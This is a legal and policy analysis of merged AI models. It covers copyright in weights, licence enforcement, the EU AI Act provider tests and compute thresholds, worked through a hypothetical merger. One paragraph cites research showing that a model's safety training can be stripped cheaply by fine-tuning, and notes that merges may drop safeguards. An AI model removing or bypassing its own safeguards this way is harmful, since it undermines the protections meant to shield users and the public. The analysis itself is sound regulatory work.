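The strongest objection is that courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that few people could read, and that a company that downloads a model copies every number exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. The developer usually doesn't own the data and selects it with largely automated tools, and US law has no separate right in databases.

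*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* treats the law on distributing models as more settled. It cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source licence can be enforced through copyright. That case concerned software that people had written, so it doesn't show whether the developer of a model has a copyright to enforce.

Lawyers and developers were still arguing in late August 2026 about whether copyright covers models. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) replied to a participant in an Open Source Initiative discussion who saw no evidence that a model can qualify for copyright, since it consists mainly of mathematical transformations. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, likewise describes weights as neither expressive works nor inventions.

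Whether copyright protects the weights could differ from model to model. A fine-tuner who writes thousands of training examples by hand probably has copyright in the examples, but that doesn't make the resulting weights the fine-tuner's expression. Someone who edits particular weights to produce a chosen behaviour has a better argument for copyright, though only in that small part of the model. M averaged the models equally, which involved no comparable choice, so M probably has no copyright of its own in the merge.

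The result is similar under EU law, though the test is different. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it reflects free and creative choices. Developers choose the data and methods, but not the billions of values that training produces. Henderson and Lemley cite European scholarship that reaches much the same conclusion.

The EU also has a database right, which protects databases that took substantial investment to make, even if they required no creativity. It covers collections of independent items that users can access individually, but a single weight means nothing outside its model. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that only investment in collecting existing material counts, not investment in creating new data. Pretraining costs a great deal, but most of that money goes into creating the weights.

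### Whether a licence can bind as a contract

Without copyright, a licensor has to rely on contract. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, which is a serious gap when models pass from one developer to another. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies and derivatives of models under different licences. A company that downloads one of these versions has made no agreement with the original developer.

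Under P's licence, any use of the weights counts as acceptance, but M can hardly accept terms it has never seen. The argument that M accepted them would be stronger if Q had included P's licence, since US courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with a copy of software and are shown to each new user. Rights holders can also require people to accept the terms before downloading. Jewitt and colleagues recommend contracts or controlled access of this kind because labels so often disappear, but such agreements bind only the people who download from the rights holder.

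A US licensor faces a further obstacle, because federal copyright law can override a contract claim under state law if the claim gives someone control equivalent to copyright. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree on how far it goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a term against commercial use of a database of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect.
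- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a lyrics website's attempt to enforce its terms against copying, because the site didn't own the lyrics and its claim amounted to a copyright claim.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of users' public posts, because this would upset the balance that Congress had struck in copyright law.

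Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against training competing models to be the least likely to be enforced. Many developers defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, and enforcing these clauses would let them deny competitors the same freedom. Non-commercial terms such as R's should survive in courts that follow *ProCD* but probably not in the Second Circuit. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced, because they protect interests such as privacy and public safety instead of controlling copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that their view leaves developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, and would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid.

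Even if these bans are valid, they may have little effect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports substantial doubts in earlier research about whether acceptable-use policies work or can be enforced. It adds that developers prohibit different things and disclose little about how they enforce their policies.

EU law leaves more scope for restricting use by contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting use by contract. By analogy, the lack of copyright in weights would not by itself make R's non-commercial term unenforceable. National contract law still applies, and German courts, for example, can strike out surprising or unreasonably one-sided standard terms, even between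 businesses. In the EU, as in the US, a contract generally imposes duties only on those who agreed to it.

### What a licensor could obtain

The remedies are much stronger under copyright. Courts in the US and the EU can order an infringer to stop and pay damages, and can order infringing copies destroyed. US law also allows up to $150,000 per work in damages for wilful infringement, without proof of loss, but only if the owner registered the work in time. To register weights, a developer would have to persuade the Copyright Office that a person authored them.

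European courts have applied these remedies to open-source licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a Milan court held in 2023 that a company that broke the terms of a BSD licence lost the licence retroactively, which made its commercial distribution an infringement. Both cases concerned ordinary software, but if the same reasoning applied to weights, a developer that modified a model and left out a required notice could lose the right to sell the modified model.

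A US court that finds only a breach of contract usually awards money for proven loss. A developer that gives its weights away will find it hard to prove that a missing notice caused any loss. R is in a better position because it could claim the fee it would have charged M for a commercial licence. German courts more readily order a party to keep a contractual promise, so R could also ask a German court to stop the sales.

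These rules are largely untested for AI models. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. A hosting site can remove a model without waiting for a court to decide who owns the weights, so a complaint to the site may achieve more than a lawsuit.

### Copying inherited from upstream training

Authors whose works an upstream developer used for training may also have claims against someone who modifies the model. They would claim that the weights contain copies of their songs, books or pictures, so anyone who copies the weights also copies those works. They don't need to hold copyright in the weights to make this claim.

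A German court accepted the central part of this argument in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics. It ruled that their presence in the model's weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though they were spread across many parameters and could be read only by running the model. The court found that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works, not lasting copies in a finished model.

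OpenAI had trained the models in that case, but the court's reasoning would also apply to a modifier. A modifier copies the weights when it downloads them, when it saves the merged model, and when it delivers that model to a customer. Under German law an author can obtain an order against this copying even if the modifier knew nothing about it, but damages require intent or negligence.

The author would still have to show that the merged model contains the work. Merging can weaken what one fine-tune memorised, because averaging dilutes its changes. It has less effect on works that the base model memorised, because both fine-tunes start from that model's weights.

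A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that a digital file can be an infringing copy but found that this model was not one, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

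The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court found that the model had memorised specific texts, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its pictures. An English court might therefore decide differently about a model that can repeat a work almost word for word. Both are first-instance decisions. OpenAI could appeal the Munich judgment to a higher regional court, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

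The US Copyright Office wrote in a 2025 report that if a model has memorised substantial protected expression, copying its weights could infringe copyright even if the person copying them took no part in training. That person could still argue fair use, and the report does not bind courts.

Jewitt and colleagues also cite *Bartz v. Anthropic* as a warning. The court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. The case is weaker evidence of a risk to modifiers than Jewitt and colleagues suggest, because a company that downloads only weights has not acquired the pirated files.

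Anyone who modifies a model and is sued over it usually can't recover the cost from the original developer. The law firm Reed Smith notes that many providers of closed models agree to cover customers sued over a model's output, while open-weight licences typically disclaim all liability.

### The worked example

P and R both have reason to complain about M's sale to D, but their positions differ because M downloaded R's model from R and never dealt with P.

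| Claim | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q, for omitting P's terms | Infringement and breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| P against M | Infringement, despite Q's Apache label | Probably none, unless M accepted P's terms |
| R against M | Infringement, and breach of contract if M accepted R's terms | Breach of contract, if M accepted R's terms |
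| R against D | Infringement | Probably none |

M's good faith would not defeat P's copyright claim, but it could protect M from damages if M had no reason to doubt Q's label. M would find it hard to argue this if Q's model page named P's model as its base, because M could then have checked P's licence.

M can remove the problem with P by accepting P's licence. But if copyright does not protect the weights, accepting would bind M by contract to terms that probably did not bind it before. M should probably accept anyway, because P's conditions are easy to meet and losing a copyright case could stop M from selling the model at all.

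Doubts about copyright help M much less against R. If M accepted the non-commercial terms when it downloaded R's model, its sale to D broke a contract with R whether or not copyright protects the weights. Removing R's contribution before any further sale is still safer.

Neither step deals with works that P's model memorised. If P trained its model on song lyrics and the merged model can still reproduce them, a German court that follows the Munich ruling could order M to stop distributing the merged model, even if M has complied with every licence.

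## When the modifier becomes the responsible provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places the main duties for a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many systems) on its provider. Whether M is a provider depends on how much it changed the models it downloaded and how it sold the result, not on copyright or licences. The European Commission has published a test for companies that modify one model, but it is hard to apply to a company that combines several.

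### Who counts as a provider

Under Article 3(3) of the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The provider need not charge for the model or be based in the EU. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. Offering the model for download is enough, and so is copying it onto a customer's servers, as M might do for D.

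M sells its model under its own name, so the remaining question is whether M developed it. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, companies can modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Neither the recital nor the articles specify how large a modification has to be. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, starts from this omission.

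The most detailed answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission intends to revise the guidelines as it gains experience, but its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offers the text of 18 July 2025.

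M's model is clearly general-purpose. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The training behind M's model used about a hundred times that much compute. D uses the model only for repair advice, but it is still general-purpose because it can do many other things.

### The one-third threshold

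According to the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Because significant change is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicative criterion based on training compute:

C_mod > ⅓ × C_orig

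C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the training compute of the original model. For large language models of the usual kind, the Commission accepts an approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If a modifier retrains all the weights without changing their number, P cancels out. The modifier then meets the criterion if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

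With 100 billion weights and 9.0×10^24 FLOP of training compute, P's model would have been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. Q trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, using 9% as much compute as P, and R used 8%. By this criterion, neither Q nor R is the provider of its own fine-tune.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on companies that modify large models. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), used a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP. Q's fine-tuning uses more than 250 times that amount, so under the draft both Q and R would have been providers.

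The final guidelines contain a fallback for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it.

| What the modifier can find out | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original model's compute | One third of that compute |
| Not the compute, but that the model has systemic risk | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Not the compute, and the model has no systemic risk | 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

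If the modifier of a model like P's doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original, the threshold falls from 3.0×10^24 to 3.3×10^22 FLOP, by a factor of 90. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for this figure. It can usually estimate it if the upstream developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens.

The European Commission describes the threshold in two slightly different ways. In its FAQ on the guidelines, it writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. In the guidelines themselves, the threshold only indicates a significant change, and every case needs its own assessment. Under the guidelines' wording, a modifier who stays below the threshold can still become a provider if the model changes enough in other ways. This difference hardly matters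 for an ordinary fine-tune, but it could decide whether someone who merges models becomes a provider, because merging uses almost no compute.

The threshold applies only to downstream companies. The April draft also applied a compute threshold to the original developer's own changes, but the Commission dropped that rule, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. If P merged two of its own fine-tunes, the result would be a later stage of the same model. The Commission mentions merging and distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from the next.

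This also affects the compliance deadline. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests that an original provider may keep this extra time while it continues to modify an old model. M could not use the extra time if its merge is a new model that reached the market later.

### Counting the compute of a combined model

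Whether a model has systemic risk is a separate question from who its provider is. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to an annex to the Commission's guidelines, if someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or starts from existing weights, the total includes the compute used to train those weights.

M's total therefore includes all the training that P, Q and R carried out, whatever each model's weight in the average. If M gave R's model a weight of only 5%, R's 0.7×10^24 would still count in full.

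The annex does not state what to do when two parents share a base. There are two ways to add up the figures, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

P's run counted once: 9.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 10.5

P's run counted twice: 9.8 + 9.7 = 19.5

Counting P's run once is the better reading. The annex refers to the compute used to train the weights that someone combines, and P did that training only once. Double counting also leads to absurd results. Averaging a model with an identical copy of itself would double its compute without changing the model. The April draft gave the higher figure somewhat more support, because in it the AI Office referred to the compute of "the original models". On either count, M's model is above 10^25 and the presumption applies.

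M's model exceeds the threshold by only 5% on the lower count, while the Commission lets providers use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. With an estimate of 10.5×10^24, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 7.4×10^24 to 13.7×10^24. M must give its best estimate, rather than a convenient number from that range, and document its assumptions. It also depends on three other companies for the data.

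A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission then considers how far the model is above 10^25, among other evidence, and it expects the standard to rise as models improve. M would have a good argument because its model is barely over the threshold and well behind the frontier of late 2026. The Commission can also change the threshold, according to the general FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk.

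For distillation, by contrast, the annex excludes the compute that trained the teachers from the student's total. That total includes only the compute used to train the student and to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, including outputs that the modifier generated and then discarded.

Suppose M trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of private text generated by Q's and R's models. The training takes 1.8×10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about a third as much, 0.6×10^24, because it doesn't involve updating the teacher models' weights. The total is 2.4×10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, however much of the teachers' ability the new model acquires. If M kept only one in ten of the generated texts, generation would take 6.0×10^24 and the total would rise to 7.8×10^24. If M put the data online for anyone to use, generation would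 not count.

A company that trains a student model from scratch has developed a new model in the ordinary sense of Article 3(3), so it is the provider and the one-third threshold does not apply.

| Method | Is the modifier the provider? | Does the parents' training compute count? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | Doubtful | Yes |
| Joining models with a small trained layer | Doubtful | Yes |
| Distilling into a new model | Yes | No |
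| Distilling into an existing model | Probably only if the modifier passes the one-third threshold | Yes for the starting model, no for the teachers |
| Calling several unchanged models | No, there is no combined model | Each model has its own total |

### Who could be the provider of M's model

One third of P's compute is about ten trillion times what M used for its average, and even the lowest fallback value is about 100 billion times what M used. M is therefore not the provider of the merged model under the indicative criterion. P is the provider only of its own base model, which has no systemic risk, and Q and R are not providers. The merged model would be presumed to have systemic risk, but it would have no provider to assess that risk.

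To address part of this problem, the AI Office proposed in its April draft that a modifier should become a provider if the original model's compute was below 10^25 and the modifier's own compute brought the total above 10^25, provided the modifier knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risk of the modified model. The final guidelines contain no such rule. Their section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only changes to models already classified as having systemic risk.

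This leaves a gap even for a company that modifies a single model. A modifier can add up to a third of the original compute without passing the threshold, which is enough to bring the total above 10^25 FLOP if the original model took more than 7.5×10^24. P's, Q's and R's models are all in this range. The draft rule would have closed the gap for further training but not clearly for merging, because it added the modifier's compute to that of only one original model. M's total would be barely more than 9.8×10^24 FLOP, still below 10^25.

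One way to find a provider for M's model is to apply Article 3(3) directly. The guidelines' threshold is for a company that modifies a model, whereas M made a third model from two others. The annex describes merging as a way someone has "created" a model. On this reading, the company that chose the parent models is responsible for the result. The reading also fits an AI Office FAQ under which obligations may shift with both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system, as reported in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

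This reading would turn many companies that changed very little into providers. If M averaged Q's model with P's base, M would only halve the changes Q had made. Yet M would become a provider after a few minutes' work, even though Q, which used 0.8×10^24 FLOP, would not be one. The Commission can hardly have intended this, since it wrote that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

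A second possible test is whether the merge significantly changed the model, regardless of compute. M would be the provider if its model could do things that neither parent could, or if merging had removed safeguards. The total crosses 10^25 because of earlier training, which is no evidence that M's model behaves differently. This weakens the argument that the merge changed the systemic risk, which relies on the presumption applying to M's model and not to either parent. Hitit and colleagues found that the gains from merging are usually small, so a plain average will often not count as a significant change, though M cannot be sure until it has tested the model.

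M could also be treated as having used the compute that trained whatever it added. If P's model is the original, the additions are Q's and R's training, which took 1.5×10^24 FLOP, or 17% of P's compute. If Q's model is the original, R's training adds 7%. Both are well below a third, but a merge of many fine-tunes could exceed it, since five like R's would add 3.5×10^24 FLOP, or 39% of P's compute. However, this reading fits the wording poorly, because "compute used for the modification" most naturally means compute that the modifier used.

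It is hard to treat any of the other companies as the provider of the merged model. P neither made it nor put it on the market, and later changes count as part of P's own model only if P or someone acting on its behalf makes them. The Commission usually regards a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but P, Q, R and M never agreed to build anything together. D would be the provider if it had commissioned the merge and marketed the model under its own name, but in the example it bought a finished model that M sells under M's name. The next section covers cases where an upstream developer's decision to exclude the EU can shift responsibility to D.

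The second reading is closest to the guidelines, and under it M is probably not the provider if it only averages the two models. The first reading has better support in the Act itself, and a court would not have to follow the guidelines. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the main actors into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. M fits none of these categories well, since it trained nothing and did not build the final product.

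M can avoid much of the uncertainty by removing R's model from the merge, which R's licence already requires. The average of P's and Q's models has a total of 9.8×10^24 FLOP, so the presumption no longer applies. If M replaces R's model with another fine-tune of P's base, the total stays within 10^25 FLOP only if the new developer used at most 0.2×10^24 FLOP.

### If M trains the merged model further

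Now suppose M keeps both parents and trains the merged model with another 3.2×10^24 FLOP, or about 5.3 trillion tokens. Whether this compute passes the threshold depends on which model is the original.

| Model treated as the original | Its compute (10^24 FLOP) | One third | Does M's 3.2 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's base model | 9.0 | 3.00 | Yes |
| R's fine-tune | 9.7 | 3.23 | No |
| Q's fine-tune | 9.8 | 3.27 | No |
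| Merged model, P's run counted once | 10.5 | 3.50 | No |
| Merged model, P's run counted twice | 19.5 | 6.50 | No |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | – | 0.033 | Yes |

P's model could count as the original because most of what is in the merged weights comes from it. But M downloaded and modified Q's and R's models, not P's. There is no obvious reason to prefer one of them to the other, though in this case both lead to the same answer.

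Technically, the merged model is the most natural starting point, since M's training began from its weights. But treating it as the original has the strange effect that each parent M adds raises the total, and therefore the amount of training M can do before becoming a provider. The guidelines also distinguish the modifier from the original provider, and only M has supplied the merged model.

Most of these readings leave M just under the threshold, but M would be unwise to rely on that. The figures are too imprecise for such a close comparison. If Q's 9.8×10^24 FLOP is accurate to within 30%, the threshold, one third of that figure, could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.2×10^24. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission could still find that training on 5.3 trillion tokens significantly changed the model, which is quite likely with so much new data. The Commission would then probably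 treat M as the provider of a model with a total of 13.7×10^24 FLOP and presume systemic risk.

M could lower its training compute to 2.9×10^24 FLOP and stay under every threshold except the fallback for unknown compute. The next company in the chain could do the same. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the compute used by successive modifiers, so a model's total training compute could grow well beyond the original amount without any modifier using more than a third of that amount.

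### Compute as a measure of change

Lawyers and researchers have objected that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. The law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that some institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. Changing safeguards can cost even less. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite experiments in which researchers removed a Llama 2 model's safety training at low cost, and others in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards without the user intending it. Such modifications would use far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

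The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. It defends the measure mainly because companies can estimate it easily, including small ones that first need to find out whether the rules apply to them. Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data in one number. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The article adds that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be.

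*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts the Commission's use of compute as the measure for now. It argues that the volume of data would be a worse measure because capability depends more on the data's quality. It also argues that providers must track compute anyway to work out their energy consumption. It asks for an optional test based on capabilities as well.

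The Commission's defence is convincing for a fine-tune of one model, where the modifier needs two numbers and can usually find both. It is much weaker for combined models, because M can know every figure exactly and still not know which to use as the original compute. The effect of a merge also can't be judged from the amount of compute, since a harmless average and one that removes a safeguard take the same number of operations.

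The alternative is to test how the modified model behaves. In the April draft, the AI Office considered benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) "still too immature" to classify models reliably. The Commission took into account advice on categorising models from a pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre, but the final guidelines contain no behavioural test for modifications. In a footnote, the Commission leaves open whether it will use benchmarks in future to decide if a model is general-purpose.

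Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. They also borrow an engineering method in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

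Under their proposal, the base model's provider would test it on general benchmarks, and the modifier would test the modified model in its intended use. Both could check a preserved copy of the base model to see whether a problem existed before the modification. They also recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. M could use it to find the compute figures it would otherwise have to request from P, Q and R.

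Such a test would suit merges better than one based on compute, because it would detect a lost safeguard even if the merge took only minutes. But the result would still depend on which model the merge is compared with. Suppose Q's model answers 70% of medical questions correctly and solves 50% of programming tasks, R's model scores 50% and 80%, and the merge scores 68% and 77%. The merge is 27 percentage points better than Q's model at programming and 18 points better than R's at medicine, but slightly worse than the better parent on each test.

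Whether this is a significant change depends on what the regulator wants to know. The merge has no new ability, so for capabilities it seems right to compare it with the better parent on each task. But it is more general than either parent, because it is good at both tasks. For safeguards, a regulator would probably want to compare the merge with the safest parent. If the merge gives a dangerous answer that this parent refused to give, that is a new risk to anyone who would otherwise have used the parent.

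### Whether the law should regulate modifiers directly

A better test would still leave open how many modifiers the law should cover. Williams and colleagues compare three policies for modifications in general, focusing mainly on the EU and the UK.

The first option is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test the modified model for dangerous new capabilities or to report incidents. This works even if the upstream developer's precautions have failed. However, there are many modifiers, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and small ones may lack the money or the information about the original model that they need to comply. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest criteria that would limit the duties to modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

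The second policy is to make upstream developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by building in safeguards or restricting what others may change. This keeps regulation focused on a few well-resourced companies. But no developer can anticipate every modification, and the regulator may be unable to intervene directly if the upstream safeguards don't work. Developers might also protect themselves by restricting too much, which would prevent useful modifications.

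The third option is to introduce no new regulation of modifiers. Governments would instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies. This is the least burdensome, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may not be enough to deal with the risks.

They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and, where a country regulates upstream developers, some duties to reduce the risks from modification. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and prepare targeted obligations in case upstream measures prove insufficient. The EU takes a similar approach, placing most duties on the original provider and setting a high threshold for everyone else. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the law, also describes the compute thresholds as relatively high and notes that the Commission expects few modifiers to pass them.

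The case for direct regulation is stronger for combined models than for ordinary fine-tunes. P can test its own model and try to make its safeguards hard to remove, but it cannot test a merge of two fine-tunes it has never seen. Q and R cannot test the merge either, because they do not know of each other. M is the first company in the chain that can. Testing the merged model would also cost M far less than the upstream developers spent on training, although a thorough evaluation for systemic risks could still be too expensive for a small company.

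Most merged models will differ little from their parents, so these arguments do not justify putting the full duties of a provider on everyone who merges two models. A narrower rule could require a modifier to test a combined model before selling it if the total compute, including that of all the parents, exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and impose further duties only if the tests reveal a significant change. That rule, a form of the April draft's second condition, would cover M's original merge but not the version without R's model.

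## What the provider of a combined model must do, and what upstream developers still owe

If the Commission or a court decides that M is the provider of its merged model, whether for making a new model out of two others or for training the merge further, M has duties towards regulators, its customer D and the public. P has similar duties for its base model. Q and R probably have none, because each used far less than a third of P's compute. Part of the training behind M's model may therefore be undocumented.

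### The basic duties

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and the EU left them unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current text.

| Duty | Who it is for |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that want to build the model into an AI system |
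| A policy for complying with copyright, including opt-outs from text and data mining | Rights holders |
| A summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | The public |

M must keep the first two sets of documents up to date for as long as the model is on the market or in use. The information must be good enough for D to understand the model and meet its own duties under the Act, though M may protect its trade secrets. For a repair assistant, the most useful part would be a list of subjects on which the model is unreliable.

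Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its documentation form marks each item as intended for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show that it complies in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

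Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign if it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules. M needs no representative because it is German, but P would need one if it were American.

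### How far the duties extend when the modification is a merge

*Recital 109* limits the duties of someone who modifies a model "to that modification or fine-tuning". The modifier can add a description of its changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the copyright policy and the public summary, which need to cover only the data used in the modification.

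This works well for an ordinary fine-tune. A company that trained P's model on another 6 trillion tokens would describe that training and rely on P's documents for the rest. It is harder to apply to M's original merge, which used no data.

On a narrow reading, M's modification is only the averaging. M would record which versions of Q's and R's models it used, their equal shares in the average and its own test results. Its training summary would be empty, and its copyright policy would have no data to cover. No public summary would mention any of the roughly 2.5 trillion tokens that Q and R trained on between them.

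On a broader reading, the modification consists of the models that M added. M would then have to summarise Q's and R's training data, and that summary would be more useful to an author checking whether a developer used their book. But neither Q nor R has to give M the information. As with the one-third threshold, the result also depends on which model counts as the original. If M modified Q's model, M would have to summarise only R's training data.

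A court could even decide that the recital doesn't apply, because it refers to modifying "a model" and M combined two. M would then have to document P's pretraining as well, which it can't do without P's help. This reading seems too strict. Recital 97 describes modified models as new models, so the limit should not stop applying just because M's model is new.

The narrow reading fits the guidelines best, though they were written for modifiers who train the model. The Commission justifies the copyright and summary duties by assuming that anyone who passes the one-third threshold has used a significant amount of data. If M became a provider by training its merge on 5.3 trillion tokens, it would have to summarise at least that data.

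Whichever reading is right, M should test the merged model itself, because the parents' results don't reliably predict how it will perform. *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, Hugging Face's copy of TNG's model card, includes two examples. On a test of how often models make up facts, the merged model had a rate of 5.5, while its three parents ranged from 7.7 to 14.3. On a mathematics test, it scored 82.3, within its parents' range of 59.4 to 91.4.

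The opening of the recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. It also exempts people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research, so a hobbyist who publishes a merged model should not have to file anything.

### Extra duties for systemic risk

M's merged model draws on 10.5×10^24 FLOP of training, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. M must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Since M can add up the parents' compute in advance, the two weeks could start before it merges anything. M must report its compute estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and explain how it calculated the estimate.

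Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the further duties in Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

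Recital 109 can hardly limit the duty to test, because M can't test an averaged model separately from the models that went into it. M would have to look for dangerous abilities that came from P's pretraining, even though P has no such duty under Article 55, because its own model is below the threshold.

The cybersecurity duty fits M's model badly. Anyone can download Q's and R's models, and anyone who knows that M weighted them equally can recreate the merge in minutes. Even perfect security on M's own servers would not stop others from obtaining the weights this way.

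The duty to report incidents could apply to the accident in the worked example. The AI Office counts a malfunction as a reportable incident if it leads, even indirectly, to serious harm to someone's health. If D's customer was badly hurt and the wrong wiring advice came from the merged model, M would have to report the accident. But M may not hear of it unless its contract requires D to pass on accident reports.

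If M contests the presumption, its duties continue while the Commission considers the matter. M can't cite its safeguards to support its case, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for integrators, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

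To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for this. M sells its model to D and so would not normally qualify. The Commission makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, but even then M would have to publish the weights under an open-source licence.

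If M instead gave the model away, the exemption would depend on the parent models' licences, and one restrictive licence would be enough to lose it.

| Term in a parent's licence | Can the merged model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Keep notices, name the developer | Yes |
| Release derivatives under the same licence (copyleft) | Yes |
| No use for listed dangerous purposes, as in OpenRAIL | Only if the bans are proportionate and address significant risks to safety, security or fundamental rights |
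| No commercial use, or research only | No |
| Separate permission above a number of users, as in Llama 4 | No |
| Separate agreement for certain commercial uses, as in Kimi K3 | No |

R's non-commercial term therefore rules out the exemption for M. Removing R's model would not be enough, because P's licence follows Llama 4's and includes the same user threshold. M would need a base model under a licence such as Apache or MIT, and fine-tunes on similar terms.

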